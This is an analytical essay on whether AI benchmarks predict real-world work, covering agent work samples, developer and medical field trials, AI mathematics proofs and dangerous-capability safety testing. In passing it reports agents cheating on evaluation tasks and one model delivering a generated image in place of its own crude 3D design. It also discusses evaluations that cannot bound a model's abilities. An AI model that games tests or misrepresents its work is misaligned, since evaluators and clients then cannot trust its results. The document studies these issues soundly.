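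Once models answer nearly every question on a closed-book test correctly, the test can miss most of their further progress on professional tasks. OpenAI reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-6 Astra and 94.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about three questions. OpenAI doesn't state whether the models had tools, but tools hardly changed GPQA scores in earlier experiments. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer edition with 122 public tasks, Astra completed 42.6% and Sol 30.3%, a difference of 15 tasks.

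The makers of a work sample choose its difficulty, just as HLE's organisers did, so the difference between 96.0 and 42.6 does not measure the gap between performance on exams and performance at work. Mercor used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. Sun and colleagues set aside 38 of their public tasks as an especially hard tier, on which almost every agent scored zero.

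### Why agents fail at these jobs

On RLI, the success rate does not fall as the human time rises, and if anything it rises slightly, even though a longer job offers more chances to go wrong. Models do seem to fail partway through jobs. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on Agents' Last Exam, earned 77.4% of the available marks but finished only 45.9% of the tasks, so it must often have done most of a job and got the rest wrong. But Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia projects take people a long time because of fiddly details, some of which a model may get through in minutes. In the February scores, too, the best model did better on the longer tasks, scoring 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and 30% on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones.

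The form of the output seems to matter more. Most RLI projects require visual or audio work, and models are still weaker with images than with text. Scale Labs examined failures by earlier agents and found that 45.6% involved poor quality, 35.7% incomplete work and 17.6% broken or wrong files, with some projects failing in more than one way. Sometimes a house's design changed from one 3D view to the next, a kind of inconsistency that multiple-choice tests don't check for.

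Agents also avoid the software that professionals use. About a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam call for a graphical program as the main tool, but the agents mostly wrote scripts. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. They conclude that the main gap is in specialist knowledge, not in the ability to carry out steps. If so, a closed-book test could in principle detect the problem, but it would need questions about how people in the field work, which GPQA does not include.

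Goals in these tests are clearer than in most offices, but they sometimes lack details. In its September revision, Mercor (2026) found that results varied from run to run partly because an agent would search the office's messages for a missing detail on one attempt but not on the next. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Closed-book questions can't show whether a model searches consistently, because they give it nothing to search.

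Irrelevant material is another likely cause. The APEX-Agents workspaces contain duplicate files and half-finished projects, and the folder for the data-breach task includes privacy laws from outside Europe. *ShellBench* (2026) reports that AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, plants misleading records. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5 scores 17.4%, although they are less than four points apart on GPQA Diamond. Neither benchmark has published scores for the same tasks without the irrelevant or misleading material, so its effect on scores can't be measured from the published results.

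Finally, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent that inspects each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center reports that this helped but doesn't say by how much. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. It made a crude, misshapen 3D model, and the attractive picture it delivered came from an image generator.

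A client or an AI judge that looked only at the picture might have been satisfied. The Center tested an AI judge by tuning it on four earlier models until its average acceptance rate matched that of the human evaluators, then running it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.3% for the humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Work samples graded by a language model may therefore, like restricted tests, predict rankings better than levels of performance. This problem is probably smaller for APEX-Agents, because its rubrics list separate facts to check and about 90% of its tasks need only a written answer.

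### Poor tools in a test with tools

Brand and Burnham argue that the first RLI scores probably understated what the models could do because of how the test was set up. Agents had one hour for projects that took people days, and their computers had little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents had to use free alternatives. In another setup, agents relied on a separate video model that garbled text, and its mistakes counted against them.

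APEX-Agents had a different fault. Its harness was a simple loop with 79 tools, many of which only wrapped well-known Python libraries in new commands. A model that already knew the libraries still had to learn the commands and manage the list of tools. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would have done better with a plain coding harness, but they did not test this.

The RLI team extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%, so poor tools were not the main reason for the low scores of early 2026. By July the agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor where needed, and the second agent as critic. The best score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. Fable 5 may account for most of the gain, but its effect can't be separated from that of the better setup in the published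 figures. The comparison between models is also not quite even, since the Center let Fable 5 spend $150 per project and the other two $50 because Fable 5 costs more per token.

Sun and colleagues tested how the choice of harness affects scores on Agents' Last Exam. Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival company's harness, while GPT-5.5 ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses. Overall, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness. A comparison between a strong model and a weak one should therefore hold up across harnesses, but the seven points that Opus 4.7 gained in Cursor are more than the gap between most neighbours on the leaderboard.

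### Tools do not make a test realistic

A test that provides tools can still leave out what matters most in a job. APEX-Agents gives the agent a document editor, a spreadsheet and a code interpreter but no web access, so a simulated lawyer can't check for court rulings issued after the test's folder of files was assembled. Closed-book tests also block web access, and the restriction has the same advantages here.

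GDPval allows web access but supplies only the files the job requires. Office workers spend much of their day finding out which version of a spreadsheet is current and who has it. Brand and Burnham consider GDPval the least realistic in this respect of the three tests they reviewed. RLI's clean folders concern them less, because freelancers do get a brief and a few files from a stranger.

None of the four tests lets the agent ask the client questions. The agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. A human designer would ask whether the client wants a warm look or a modern one, send a sketch, and change it after a complaint. RLI also leaves out jobs that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, where conversation is the main part of the work. Testers could include some of this conversation by simulating the client. *Mining Agent Skills from Production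 Traces* (2026) describes a set of 516 customer-support and helpdesk tasks in which a simulated user holds private information that the agent has to ask for.

Brand and Burnham conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. They expect models that improve on these tests to become more useful in practice, but mostly as assistants that do separate pieces of work while people plan, delegate and check. This seems to be the right reading of the tests. A model that scored 100% on GDPval might also be good at working out what a confused client needs, but its score would not be evidence of that.

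### How much of the economy the tests cover

Sun and colleagues divided professional computer work into 55 fields and mapped existing benchmarks onto them. GDPval covers 16 fields and RLI covers 14. Sixteen major benchmarks together miss 13 fields. By subject matter, the old closed-book test MMLU covers 26 fields, more than GDPval, but it consists of questions about those fields rather than work in them.

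The 55 fields are a small part of the economy. The official US classification has 867 detailed occupations. To draw up their list, Sun and colleagues used a language model to select the occupations whose main products can be made on a computer and checked objectively. That left 117, or about one in seven. They then added a few new kinds of work that the classification lacks. None of the tests in this section cover electricians or cooks, because their work is mainly physical.

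Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields because its makers drew up the list. But its 122 current public tasks are spread thinly, with 19 in business and finance and two each in law and education. A law firm can learn almost nothing from two tasks. Averages over a whole profession can also mislead. On Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the leading model scored 67.3% on consulting tasks, while the best score on investment banking was 55.7%.

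### Should work samples replace restricted tests?

The best argument for replacing exam-style tests with work samples is that work samples are much closer to the work they are used to predict. Watching a model try to produce a floor plan that a client would accept is better evidence of whether it can do so than its answers to any number of physics questions. Scores on work samples also still have room to rise, so they can show progress that GPQA scores no longer can.

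But they cost far more. One run of a leading agent on one task of Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10, and Snorkel AI estimates that running Claude Opus 5.5 on the 147 tasks of the older edition costs $1,340. With a limit of $150 per project, running Fable 5 on RLI could have cost up to $36,000, not including the evaluators' pay. A large company could afford that for an important purchase, but a researcher comparing 50 training methods could not, and would sensibly use a cheap restricted test for most of them.

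It is also unclear how reliable the grading is. Scale Labs reports that RLI's evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but this can't show that they recognise acceptable work. Early agents failed nearly every project, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on 94% of them. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval's experts are led to judge work as paying customers would, instead of by its appearance.

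Agents' Last Exam avoids most of this by using scripts, but this excludes work that scripts can't check. Its guidelines reject the task of designing a role-playing game with monsters and recommend having the agent reproduce an existing game. Copying a game is easier to mark, but it leaves out the design work that professional game designers are paid to do. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, describes a similar trade-off, in which tasks designed by experts have the most precisely stated requirements, but tasks built from real workspaces reproduce more of what delegating a job involves.

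Work samples also become outdated. Brand and Burnham found dead links in two of GDPval's 220 public tasks, and about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has passed. One task is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Replacing old tasks solves this but makes scores hard to compare over time. Between the two editions of Agents' Last Exam, Astra's completion rate rose from 34.2% to 42.6% and Opus 5.5's from 38.2% to 43.4%. Both editions tested the same models, so the different tasks probably account for most of the rise.

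When an agent fails a work sample, it is also hard to tell why. A floor plan could be rejected because the agent didn't know the building rules, misread a scanned drawing, handled the software badly or ran out of money. A developer needs to know which, and can find out by testing the parts separately and switching tools on and off. This is the best reason to keep restricted tests even where a good work sample exists. Evidence from hiring people is another reason for caution, since tests of job knowledge predicted performance at least as well as work samples did.

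Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is weak evidence against the test, because companies are slow to change how they work, but it does suggest that GDPval was a poor early warning of automation. The article recommends trying AI on one's own tasks instead. Its author tried three, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They included rebuilding the web page for an economic model and copying an article with its footnotes to a publishing site. The AI systems of early 2026 did none of the three well enough to use.

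Those systems are out of date, but a firm can still use the method by giving a model 20 of the firm's past jobs, along with its files and software. This work sample fits the firm's needs far better than GDPval can, and the firm's staff can answer the model's questions. With only 20 jobs, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Twenty jobs are therefore enough to show whether a model fails or succeeds at most of the firm's work, but not to choose between two good models.

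## Evidence from real use: field trials and mathematical research

A firm that tries a model on 20 of its past jobs learns how good the model's work is, but not how much it would help its users. That also depends on how well they describe the task, whether they notice mistakes and how quickly they could have done the job themselves. A few studies have measured this help directly, mostly in software, medicine and office work.

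### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

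Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Coding benchmarks would not have predicted the slowdown either. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That benchmark gives agents tools to edit files and run code, but it does not include a programmer working with them.

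Suppose a programmer needs *T* hours to do a task alone, or can first spend *c* hours prompting a model, waiting for it and checking its work. The result is usable with probability *p*, which a benchmark score can at best estimate. Otherwise, the programmer does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*. If the model succeeds half the time, a newcomer who needs four hours alone saves time on average if *c* is less than two hours, but an expert who needs 40 minutes saves time only if *c* is less than 20 minutes.

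The calculation ignores partly usable drafts, but the details of the trial are consistent with it. Programmers lost more time on tasks they knew well, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. However, the trial covered only sixteen people working on large, mature projects, and Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

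A second METR experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

METR struggled to measure AI's effect because programmers had come to depend on it. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken. METR could therefore measure AI's effect only for the programmers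 who agreed to take part and the tasks they chose to submit.

Coding scores rose between the two experiments, so they would have predicted the direction of the change. The size of the change is too uncertain to show whether the scores would also have predicted its pace.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's merge study examined whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept patches (proposed changes to a program) that pass a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches addressed 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 21%.

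Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the 68% rate for human patches, which narrows the gap from 35 points to 24. Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61 and 60), but the maintainers found far more to criticise in the quality of GPT-5's code. It is less clear whether acceptance by maintainers is falling further behind test scores. Acceptance rose about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to four points, with a very large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

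These agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer complains. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems with style. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that benchmark tests taken from a real project may also be too strict and reject valid patches, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR ran a small check for this and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

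SWE-bench scores therefore poorly predicted how much of a model's code a project would accept, even though the agents had the usual tools. Reviewing AI code seems to have stayed a bottleneck since then. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Developers were still producing more, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output. These data cannot show that AI caused the change, because no randomly chosen group worked without it.

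### Developers' choices between models

None of the studies above compared enough models to test a ranking. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten, using a free add-on for a code editor. The add-on showed programmers two models' suggestions for the next piece of code and recorded which one they accepted. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. The resulting ranking correlated at only 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with three static coding benchmarks, but at 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

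The kind of task probably explains much of this. Models in the add-on mostly had to fill a gap in the middle of existing code, while static benchmarks tend to use self-contained problems such as competition questions. Chat models filled gaps so poorly that Chi and colleagues had to write special prompts for them. On a separate test, these prompts raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 7% to 49%. The ranking therefore depends partly on the add-on's software, as rankings of agents depend on their harness.

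With only ten models, the true correlation could be 0.5 even though the measured one is near zero, and five of the ten were close in strength. The votes are also an imperfect measure of which code worked. Half of them came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing, so they reflect which code looked right to the user. Still, a company choosing a model for this sort of code completion in 2025 would have learned very little from the static benchmarks.

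### Members of the public seeking medical advice

A study led from Oxford is the clearest case of closed-book scores failing to predict performance in real use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical situations that doctors had written. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a health website.

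| Model | Named a relevant condition, tested alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right care, tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With each model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often and chose the right care about as often.

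In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Users also had trouble picking out the good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random.

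The figures for conditions probably exaggerate how much accuracy fell when people used the models. Naming one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer, and a model asked to name all of them can give a long list, while users named 1.3 on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because models and participants both had to pick one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that choice, and participants got about 43% right.

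The researchers also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Across models and scenarios, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did.

Users of Command R+ named no more relevant conditions than the other groups did, even though it searches online before it answers. Making the test more realistic by having GPT-4o play the patient did not help either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. Adding simulated clients to a work sample may therefore not show how a model will perform with real ones.

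The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger, which could help users if the models ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will do any better, which only another trial with real users could show.

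### Consultants, analysts and managers

Professionals who used AI for their own kind of work benefited much more from it. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks lasting about 26 minutes. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of 13 models released at different times. The work took about 8% less time for each year later that the model was released.

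The yearly saving was 10.7% on analytical tasks, such as interpreting the results of an experiment, and 4.8% on tasks that required other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% figure is uncertain, and the true saving could be zero or nearly as high as on analytical tasks. The evidence on earnings is firmer. Participants received more money for good work, and having any AI model raised their earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks involving other software.

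Merali tested chatbots with little or no access to tools, so participants had to operate the spreadsheet and the email program themselves. An agent that can do these things might save far more time. The result shows what happens when a model without tools helps with work that needs them. This fairly describes many offices in 2024, but not offices that use current agents.

Merali related the results to the models' release dates and training compute, not to benchmark scores. Since those scores rise with release date, anyone following them would have correctly expected people to work faster with newer models, but wrongly expected better work from people using newer models. On analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged over six. People using the models averaged about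 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. With the best models, participants would have earned more by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

People do not always hold a good model back in this way. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, found that ten times more training compute made the work 12.3% faster and raised its quality. Perhaps translators can tell when a model's sentence is better than theirs because they can check both against the original, whereas consultants have nothing to check a strategy report against.

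### From contests to research in mathematics

Tests without tools have predicted real work best in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, and both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

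At the time, it was unclear how much this result meant. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the problems happened to be poorly suited to measuring progress. The coach of the US team rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 for difficulty and the sixth at 50, and a Google system had solved a problem rated 40 a year earlier. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, however, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and none of the five proofs had a logical gap.

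Research results did not follow immediately either. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that models' ideas for deep open problems were "almost always sort of nonsense". The gold medals were therefore a poor measure of research ability for at least half a year.

Meanwhile, the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*) to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Corrections to the benchmark may account for some of the rise. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has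 exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Models can also run Python during the test, so it is not closed-book.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged help from AI rose over the same months, from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

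*The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as finding an exact solution. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction completely new.

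On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that its models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the day after the announcement, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that researchers had regarded the algebraic problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

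The gold medals came about 15 months before the Unique Games proof. They were an early sign that models could produce long arguments without errors, which research also requires. But they couldn't be used to predict when the proof would come, and better tests helped little with timing. In March 2025 Todd expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had passed that score by the end of 2025. It is also hard to judge from the research results how well models do on open problems in general, since calculating a success rate requires the number of problems they tried as well as the 372 successes.

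### Did contests add anything to the calendar?

The contests may have had no special value as predictors. Models were improving at nearly everything, so scores on a customer-service benchmark would also have risen before the Riemann proof. In Zhu's analysis of leaderboard scores, release date explained about half of the variance in the main factor. One sequence of events in one field is not enough to distinguish a real predictor from any other number that was rising.

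The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP fit this view, since they suggest that rival companies' models had reached the same level at about the same time. The difference between fields fits it less well. In July 2026 the best agent completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and within three months models were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. If every ability had risen with the date, models should not have become so much better at mathematics than at freelance work. Contest results had already shown in 2025 that models were unusually strong at mathematics. This comparison is rough, because the makers of each test choose how hard it is, but it is evidence that the contest results gave information about models' mathematical ability beyond what the date alone gave.

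Even if contest scores are not a good measure of research ability, training on problems with checkable answers should improve a model's results in both contests and research. A contest score would then indicate how well this training is working, which makes it useful in mathematics. But this is no reason to trust an exam score in a field where such training is difficult.

A better test would give the same open problems to several models that were released in the same month but have different contest scores. The contests would have to be new, because the leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on the old ones.

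### Why medicine turned out differently

Mathematicians can state an open problem completely when they give it to a model. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. A patient, by contrast, may not know which symptoms matter, so a doctor has to ask. Whoever writes an exam question about the same patient has already done that part of the doctor's job by including every relevant fact.

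Mathematicians can also recognise a correct answer with little effort. If a model has a chance *p* of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand and 5,000 attempts, that is 99.3%. A proof checker can then reject the failures. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), but they do not have to read millions of lines to do so. A patient who asked for 5,000 diagnoses would have no comparable way to find the right one. Users in the Oxford study could barely tell good suggestions from bad when they had two or three.

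It also helps when the user is an expert. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas, and that he says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. But expertise alone is not enough. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

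Finally, the two fields define success differently. A proof counts as a success in mathematics even if few people understand it and it has no practical use. When Aaronson wrote about the October proofs, hardly anyone had understood any of them, and in an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he said he knew of no direct practical use for the results. In medicine, a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who doesn't believe it and stays at home.

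Software lies between the two. A computer can check whether a patch passes its tests, but before accepting it, a project's maintainers must also read the code and judge it by standards that nobody has fully written down. This is probably why SWE-bench scores predict whether a model's code will pass tests much better than they predict whether a project will use it.

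## Safety testing: restricted scores as evidence that a model is not dangerous

Restricted tests tend to make a model look weaker than it will be in use, because they leave out tools it will have then. A buyer who rejects a model because of a misleadingly low score loses a useful product but can try again later, whereas a regulator who trusts the same score may let a dangerous model reach millions of people.

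Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and a screening test flags nine of them along with 27 of the 90 safe ones. One of the 64 models that pass is dangerous (1.6%). Now suppose four of the nine flagged dangerous models show the dangerous ability only when they have tools, and the test withholds tools. Five of the 68 models that pass are then dangerous (7.4%). Passing is still weak evidence of safety, because it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 7.4%, but a regulator who expected 1.6% would be badly misled.

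### A lower bound where safety needs an upper one

People often read a restricted score as a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems unaided should solve at least 60% with a computer and the web, because it can ignore them. But a safety case needs an upper bound, meaning evidence that the model can't do more than a certain amount. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 could break about half of Iordache's ciphers with software but hardly any without it, so its score without tools was not evidence that it couldn't break ciphers.

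A restricted score is a lower bound on a model's performance with tools only if the model knows when not to use them, which the models in Zhang and colleagues' calculator experiment often did not. The score must also come from ability, not from leaked answers or cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, monitoring software flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

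Finally, the real task must be no harder than the test. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has a known answer, but someone trying to misuse a model has to work out what to ask, obtain materials and carry out the advice. A test that omits these steps is too narrow, the first of Messick's two faults, and can overstate the danger.

METR treated its own scores, from tests with tools, as rough upper bounds on what agents could do in the real world. It had seen agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Testing without tools understates a model's ability, while tidy tasks overstate it, so a low score is reassuring only if the overstatement is at least as large as the understatement. METR's reading was reasonable because it gave the model tools and up to 32 million tokens per attempt, which should have kept the understatement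 small. In a test without tools, a tester usually can't tell which error is larger.

METR also projected the trend in OpenAI's models to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't refute the projection, because the estimate ranged from 8.5 to 55 hours and the projection covered only OpenAI. Still, a worst case based on one company's past models was a poor guide to what the industry would have five months later.

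An upper bound also requires tasks that the model fails, and testers are running short of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours with an upper limit of 60 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound. METR judged from the trend and a little extra information from Anthropic that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

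### What rules and developers require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can meet them by following a Code of Practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These methods must match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Examples include tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power during the test. A closed-book score alone can hardly meet this standard if the model will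 be able to search and run code when people use it.

The institute also examined what eight developers report about their elicitation. One reported practice is to count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt then scores 67%. This is a sensible way to test for misuse because attackers can also retry, but they get the full benefit only if they can recognise which attempt succeeded.

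The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed, if several conditions hold. One is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, or only negligibly higher, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks".

But two models can match on such a benchmark and differ widely as agents, as DeepSeek's V4-Flash and the preview of V4-Pro did. As safeguards, the Code also requires developers to check for new ways the model could cause harm and for known differences between the models, including in their access to tools, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. In DeepSeek's case, though, someone would have had to run an agent benchmark to notice the difference.

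*Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

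An outside tester with two weeks of access also can't try every harness, and a better one may add nothing to a model's score or nearly 30 points. METR therefore asks developers what they know. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report.

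For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR has had much wider access in other work. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies use them.

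This information makes up for some of what a short test leaves out, but it comes from companies with an interest in the result. METR's reviews also do not certify that a model meets a company's own rules. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

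Developers have often used written questions to judge whether a model could help a novice do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

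The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, and three of these formed the core sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
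| Forecast to complete the core sequence | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

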